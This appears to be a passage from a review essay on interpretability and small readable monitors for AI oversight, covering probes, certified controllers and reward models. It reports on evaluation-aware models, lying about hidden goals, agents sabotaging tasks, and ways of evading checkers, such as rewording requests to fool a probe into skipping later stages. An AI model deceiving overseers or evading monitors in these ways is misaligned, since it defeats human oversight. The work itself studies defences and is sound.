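A reader can safely ignore a part if they can put a limit on its effect. The eigenvalues of a bilinear layer give such a limit for one layer, but nobody has a useful limit for a whole language model.

### Separate facts and separate modules

Another reply is to keep the facts in a database and make only the procedure that uses them readable. Even an enormous database can be easy to check, because people can look up one entry at a time. Li's results give this idea some support, since reasoning seems to be compressible in a way that facts are not. According to a trend that Li cites, the number of parameters needed for a given level of reasoning halves about every three and a half months. Li found no such trend for knowledge when testing models on 1,311 facts of varying obscurity. Across 100 open models, newer ones knew no more than older ones of the same size.

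Li also looked at models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A model's total number of parameters predicted its knowledge better than the number used per token, as one would expect if much of the network works as storage.

But a smaller procedure may still be too big to read. A model with 7 billion parameters would have to be halved 24 more times to reach the size of the network that ARC couldn't explain. At the current rate that would take seven years, and the trend is very unlikely to last that long. Li also assumes that a network's parameters can be divided into facts, procedures and language skills, but doesn't show where the boundaries are. Much of what an overseer cares about, such as how a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, isn't clearly a fact or a procedure.

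Programmers cope with millions of lines of code by dividing them into modules. They can use a sorting function without reading its code, because its description contains all they need to know. If every description covered ten modules, ten levels would be enough for 10 billion parts, and a reader could follow a question from top to bottom by reading ten descriptions.

This depends on the descriptions being very accurate. If each of ten descriptions is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 90 percent of the time. Programmers also design modules to affect one another as little as possible, which ordinary training doesn't do. Gao and colleagues review designs that impose modules, such as networks in which a router sends each input to a few specialised "experts". The routing makes training more complicated and can limit what the model learns.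 Gao and colleagues also point out that experiments on individual components of ordinary networks give very detailed results that are hard to combine into an account of the whole network.

### Letting AI do the reading

AI systems read much faster than people and don't get bored, so perhaps they could read the model and report what they find. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim already use a language model to write the short Python conditions that describe single weights.

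Most weights still have no reliable description, even in sparse models. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a description that passed the strictest test. Stronger language models found more descriptions, so these shares might be higher with today's best models, which are well ahead of the ones used in this study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Leo Gao suggests a harder test for descriptions of a network's units. Researchers would replace each unit's real activity with the activity its description predicts, and check whether the network still works as well. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of.

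Describing each of 8 billion weights with a little program would produce billions of programs, more than any person could read, so another AI system would have to summarise them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test can check a single condition, but not a summary of a billion conditions. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. If each program cost about 9 cents, the price Hayes and colleagues paid per attention head, the total would be about $720 million, which the largest AI companies could afford, and prices tend to fall.

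One objection is that the overseer now has to trust the AI that does the reading, which is just as opaque as the model it describes. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, similarly argues that systems that put a network's internal activity into words can hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given sentence. Barez and colleagues discuss guardrails for automated interpretability, including ways to combine it with human analysis.

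The objection is weaker when people can check the output without trusting its author. For example, they can test whether a Python condition predicts when a weight matters.

Even then, whether a description passes depends heavily on the test. Suppose that 80 percent of a weight's effect comes from import statements and 20 percent from prompts that mention 2024. A description that mentions only import statements would pass, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require it to account for just 75 percent of the effect. An honest AI might leave out the 2024 prompts because they are rare, and a dishonest one might leave them out on purpose. If the test text never mentions 2024, the description will appear to account for the whole effect. An overseer could raise the threshold and add unusual text, but fewer descriptions would pass, and the overseer would have to guess which unusual text to add.

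### Is full understanding a sensible aim?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand large models completely. Leo Gao is in favour and gives two main reasons. First, two explanations of a model's behaviour, one innocent and one not, may predict the same outputs, and knowing the mechanism can show which is right. Gao compares this to switching to a proper debugger after looking for a fault by printing a few values at a time. Second, future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

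Gao thinks progress has been good. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's sparse models now do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. The next goal could be a fully readable version of GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, from which researchers might learn how to build a readable GPT-2.

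Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, and says that randomly chosen units in the sparse models are much less readable than those in the published circuits. This matters for the third premise because anyone reading the whole model would have to read all of its units.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, has become more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's team now prefers to pick a specific safety problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and use the simplest method that works.

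In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, in part because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activity that accompanied this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 percent of the time. They could learn that the original result was misleadingly good without understanding the rest of the network.

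*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler ones on a set task, they will abandon methods that improve understanding without improving the score. Another critic, commenting on Gao's post, warns that if developers train a model to remove a warning sign they have found inside it, the model may learn to hide the sign. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause.

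The disagreement may be smaller in practice than it sounds. The commenter who calls complete understanding unattainable also likes most of the research aimed at it and wants some people to continue it. The commenter sees little reason to call "full understanding" ambitious if it comes to mean good but imperfect answers to particular questions.

Researchers at ARC think that the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complicated models, and that networks with a few hundred parameters should become easy to understand before anyone expects to understand networks with billions. But their ultimate goal is an algorithm that can estimate any property of a model from its structure, such as the probability of a very rare failure, and they say that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. If they succeed, an overseer could learn how often a model will fail without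 anyone understanding the model.

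## Readable models on oversight tasks

An overseer doesn't need to understand an AI system completely to check or limit it. A separate, much smaller model can do the checking. How readable that model can be depends mainly on its inputs. Some checkers need only a few named quantities, such as the angle of a robot's arm or the number of files an AI agent has deleted. A monitor for a language model may take in thousands of unnamed numbers from inside the network. A filter for harmful requests starts from raw text, which has to be turned into numbers first.

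### Tables with named columns

Billa and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on named variables. They tested nine readable methods on 137 data sets where the task was to predict a number, and seven on 79 data sets with a yes-or-no answer. On the numerical tasks, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. An EBM is a modern generalised additive model, which in this study could also include up to two joint effects, each of a pair of inputs. The next three were symbolic regression with PySR, another additive model, and polynomials with a sparsity penalty. When the researchers compared scores instead of ranks, they found no statistically significant difference between the EBM and symbolic regression. Symbolic regression was not tested on the yes-or-no tasks. There, the EBM had a slight lead, a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes was clearly worst, and the rest performed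 similarly.

Another test is relevant to overseers, who often care about unusual cases. The researchers left a quarter of the outcomes, such as the highest values, out of training and then tested the methods on them. The EBM, symbolic regression and the other additive model stayed ahead, while the polynomials did worse.

Symbolic regression performed relatively worse on data sets with many rows. Tripling its training time to 15 minutes made almost no difference on ten of them. Its formulas stayed very small however many rows there were, and Billa and colleagues think the penalty on length is the likely cause. This fits the earlier calculation that more data justify more coefficients. A rule that keeps formulas short will tend to reduce accuracy more as data accumulate.

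The study includes no opaque methods, so it can't show how much performance is lost by choosing readable ones. TabArena, a public leaderboard with 51 data sets, includes both kinds. It uses Elo ratings, as competitive chess does, and fixes a standard random forest at 1,000. A 400-point lead means the higher-rated method should win about 91 percent of the time (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). These ratings come from *Thinking in Depth* (2026).

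| Method | What it is | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | pretrained transformer | 1,883 |
| TabPFN-3 | pretrained transformer | 1,729 |
| LightGBM, tuned | sum of many decision trees | 1,483 |
| Linear model, tuned | weighted sum of the inputs | 1,033 |
| Random forest, untuned | average of many decision trees | 1,000 |

The two leaders are tabular foundation models. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe such a model as a transformer trained once on millions of artificial tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without being fitted to that table.

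The table doesn't include the EBM. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that collects leaderboard results, puts it about 160 points behind LightGBM, which means LightGBM would beat it about 72 percent of the time. The two gaps added together imply that TabFM would beat an EBM about 96 percent of the time, although the figures come from different versions of the leaderboard.

But Elo counts wins and ignores their size, and an overseer may accept a readable model that is slightly less accurate. On the small tables that Chen and colleagues used, their formulas did worse than a neural network on white wine data but explained 79 percent of the variation in body fat among 252 people, compared with 69 percent for the best conventional method. The comparison did not include a tabular foundation model.

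Like their heart disease formula, the shorter of their body-fat formulas contains a sine that makes no medical sense,

sin(738.74 × neck + …),

where "neck" is the neck's circumference in centimetres. This sine repeats every 0.085 millimetres, less than the thickness of a sheet of paper. For someone who weighs 180 pounds, it can move the prediction by 1.6 percentage points of body fat in either direction, depending on a difference that no tape measure can detect. A reader can spot this in seconds, and the accuracy score gives no hint of it. Yet Chen and colleagues printed the formula and described its choice of variables as consistent with published models. Having a readable model didn't ensure that its readers would catch the problem.

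### Controllers that come with a proof

A controller takes readings from a machine and decides what the machine does next. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained KANs as controllers and proved that they keep a system out of forbidden states. The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state x with three properties:

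- B(x) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start;
- B(x) > 0 in every forbidden state;
- B never rises as the system moves.

If B starts at or below zero and never rises, it can't become positive, so the system can't reach a forbidden state. Suppose a cart starts somewhere between −1 and 1 and must never reach −2 or 2, and the controller makes the cart's position x change at the rate −x. B(x) = x² − 2 is a certificate because it is at most −1 at the start, is at least 2 in the forbidden region, and changes at the rate 2x × (−x) = −2x², which is never positive.

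For harder systems, the program has to search for both functions.

1. Train one KAN as the controller and another as the certificate, until the conditions hold at every sampled state.
2. Prune both networks and replace their curves with named functions, which gives two formulas.
3. Ask a solver, a program that reasons about formulas, to find any state that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training data and repeat. If it proves that there are none, stop.

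Zhang, Lv and colleagues tried this on eight systems whose states consist of two to nine numbers. One was a pendulum that must balance upright without leaning more than 30 degrees, and another was an aircraft that must avoid a collision. The program certified a controller for each system within an hour. FOSSIL 2.0 and nncontroller, two tools that use ordinary networks, succeeded on three systems and one system respectively.

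The comparison favours KANs, because the researchers gave the ordinary networks the same number of layers and units as the KANs. For the nine-dimensional system, both had a single unit in the middle. A KAN of this shape has ten curves and about 100 adjustable numbers before pruning, while an ordinary network has about 12 adjustable numbers. A larger ordinary network might have succeeded. On the two simplest systems, the ordinary networks that succeeded were also faster.

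Training continued until the conditions held at every sampled state, but in seven of the eight systems the solver still rejected at least one candidate before anyone used the controller. Each flaw may have been between the samples, or the conversion to formulas may have introduced it.

The short formulas helped because a solver could check them quickly, and no one had to read them. On the four-dimensional system, checking took 1.2 seconds in total for the KANs and 153 seconds for FOSSIL 2.0. The certificate covers only the equations that describe the system, so someone still has to check that they match the real machine.

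### Policies written as trees and formulas

A certified controller may still perform poorly, and work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, gives better evidence about performance. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a deep network. Its trees did as well as the networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at a version of Pong. The researchers also proved that their tree for a simplified Pong never loses. In 2021 Mikel Landajuela and colleagues searched for short formulas that choose a machine's actions. Across eight standard control tasks, the formulas did better on average than seven deep reinforcement learning methods.

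So readable models can match deep networks at controlling simple simulated machines, provided, again, that the inputs are named quantities. VIPER's Pong tree used quantities such as the ball's position rather than the screen image. A robot with only a camera would first need a network to find the ball, and an overseer couldn't learn what mistakes that network might make by reading the tree.

### A polynomial that watches a language model

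Many monitors for language models are probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. The simplest is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend this to a polynomial of degree five that detects harmful prompts:

s = w₀ + w·z + Σ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, summed over k = 2, …, 5 and r = 1, …, 64.

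Here z is the activity in one layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and a positive s means "harmful". For Google's Gemma-3-27B, z has 5,376 numbers. The first two terms are the linear probe, and each higher degree adds 64 weighted sums of the numbers in z, with each sum raised to that power.

This method trains the linear part first and freezes it, then trains the second-degree terms to improve on it, freezes those, and continues up to degree five. GMDH also freezes each layer before adding the next, but it keeps only the best candidates, whereas this method keeps all 64 terms of each degree.

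Because each stage works without the later ones, the monitor can stop early. For example, it might use the linear probe's answer if the predicted probability of harm is below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and compute the second-degree terms only for prompts in between. On Gemma, stopping early was often about as accurate as always using the full polynomial, and on average it used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

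Oldfield and colleagues tested the monitors on about 1,700 prompts, many written to get past safety measures. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags.

| Monitor | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Bilinear | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
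| Small deep network (MLP) | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial matches or slightly beats an MLP of the same size on all four models. This supports the premise that such models can match deep networks on oversight tasks, at least when the deep network is also small and both use the same activity. But the linear probe is never more than 1.4 points behind. The higher degrees help more with some kinds of harm. On Gemma, they raised accuracy by almost 10 points for requests about private information and for stereotypes.

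The polynomial also scored higher than several language models acting as monitors, including GPT-4o mini (88.5 against 86.6). Those models are old and had no training on this kind of data, so the result is little evidence of how the polynomial compares with today's monitors.

### What its terms tell a reader

An analyst can calculate exactly how much any pair of units added to a polynomial monitor's score. Oldfield and colleagues did this for a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. The second-degree monitor gave the request a score of 18.11, far above zero. Units 4830 and 2483 were among the pairs that contributed most, together adding 0.005.

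The number is exact but not very informative. Gemma's 5,376 units form about 14 million pairs, and the monitor would have flagged the prompt just as confidently without this pair. Nobody has said what unit 4830 represents. At degree five there are nearly 4 × 10¹⁶ possible terms. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations "lack obvious legibility to humans". They also tried the version that would have been easiest to read, with one weighted sum per degree instead of 64, but it often did no better than the linear probe.

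The researchers didn't test whether the contributions help anyone catch a mistake. When the monitor did go wrong, they found the probable reason by reading the prompts rather than the polynomial. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, only 44 percent of the prompts that the polynomial flagged were labeled toxic. The wrongly flagged prompts included requests such as one for a love story in which the girl dies, and the researchers concluded that the two data sets were labeled by different standards.

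Giving the monitor more meaningful inputs could make it more readable. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) first reduces the activity of small language models to about 29 directions related to chosen concepts, then fits a second-degree polynomial to those. Twenty-nine inputs have only 435 squares and products, few enough for a person to read. The task was to detect subject-verb agreement errors such as "the keys is". On the largest of three models, the reduced polynomial scored the faulty sentence above a correct one in 87 percent of comparisons, compared with 79 percent for a bilinear probe on the full activity and 74 percent for a linear probe. Meaningful inputs therefore shortened the polynomial and improved accuracy on this task, though subject-verb agreement is far simpler than harm.

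Sparse autoencoders are another source of inputs that people can describe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes probes that use only the few features that differ most between the two classes. But *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which such features don't consistently outperform simple linear probes.

### Catching agents that sabotage their task

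Later monitors have been used for harder problems than flagging prompts. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts to detect when a model says something it believes to be false. They then applied the probes to AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the model's internal activity for the answers "Yes" and "No".

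In one set of tests, the best probes scored a harmful action higher than a harmless one in 98.7 percent of comparisons. The best language model monitor, which read the agent's actions, did so in 97.7 percent and cost far more to run. However, it wasn't given the agent's reasoning, which might have revealed the plan.

This work still uses polynomials, such as the covariance probe, one of four kinds of probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that a covariance probe measures how different parts of the activity rise and fall together over a text, which makes it a second-degree function of the activity. Another of the four is a small transformer, which is no more readable than any other transformer.

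Two versions of a model denied having a certain hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so no reader could tell from the text which model was lying. The transformer probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

Those rates would still leave an overseer with a lot of work. If one denial in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 denials will contain 100 lies. The probe will catch 94 of them and flag 2,997 honest denials, about 32 false alarms for every lie it catches. Someone has to sort the lies from the false alarms, and a monitor that gave an understandable reason for each flag could make this much faster. None of these results shows that a readable monitor would speed up the sorting, because a polynomial over unnamed units doesn't give an understandable reason.

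### Scoring answers

Developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so a fault in the reward model can spread to the language model. An additive reward model lets people see which qualities produced a score. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues released in 2024, rates each answer on 19 named scales, such as honesty, safety and verbosity. A small network sets the weight of each scale according to the prompt, and the final score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

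On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ArmoRM outscored GPT-4 acting as a judge and came close to a reward model about 40 times its size. Opaque models soon overtook it. ArmoRM's developers found that most of its ratings went up with the length of the answer. The named scales helped them deal with this fault by subtracting a share of the verbosity rating from each rating.

But a language model with 8 billion parameters produces ArmoRM's ratings, so ArmoRM, like Guide Labs' Steerling, is readable only in its last step. If the model gives a confident falsehood a high honesty rating, a reader will see the rating but no sign of the mistake. Every system in this section that judges text has the same limitation, because a language model first turns the words into numbers.

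### Can a small checker oversee a far more capable model?

A checker can be much simpler than the system it checks when checking the work is easier than doing it. For the nine-dimensional system of Zhang, Lv and colleagues, training took 1,363 seconds and checking took 0.21 seconds. A short program can check a very long proof. A rule that stops an AI agent from spending more than $100 a day works however clever the agent is, as long as every payment is checked against it. An overseer can read such a rule in full and know what it guarantees.

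Probes can be small because they use information the large model has already computed. The linear probe for Gemma has 5,377 parameters, about one for every 5 million in the model, and it can detect a harmful request only because Gemma's activity already contains information about whether the request is harmful. This dependence can help the overseer, since a more capable model may represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests more clearly. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes became more effective as the monitored model grew.

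More capability can also make the information harder for a simple probe to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes its answer, whether the answer will be right. Linear probes and small MLPs usually did about equally well. But when gpt-oss-20b used its highest reasoning setting, the linear probe scored 0.64 on one measure, where 0.5 is chance, and the MLP scored 0.76. Extended reasoning seems to have changed the model's activations so that a weighted sum of them separated right from wrong answers less well. An overseer who used only the linear probe, the more readable of the two, would have missed some of the information.

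A small checker is least likely to succeed when it has to judge the content of the work. To tell whether a long program contains a hidden vulnerability, it needs to know a lot about programming, and a model that knows that much is hard to keep small. The system under oversight may also look for whatever the checker misses, and a readable checker makes this easier. If a filter blocks a published list of phrases, for example, the system can use other phrases. The spending rule doesn't have this weakness, because knowing the limit doesn't help an agent exceed it.

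Overseers can use a small checker for the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a larger, less readable model. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a language model as the last stage of their polynomial. The larger model can correct the small checker's mistakes only when the checker has low confidence. For example, the chain might stop whenever the linear probe is at least 90 percent confident. A harmful request worded to make the probe 95 percent confident that it is harmless would then never reach the later stages.
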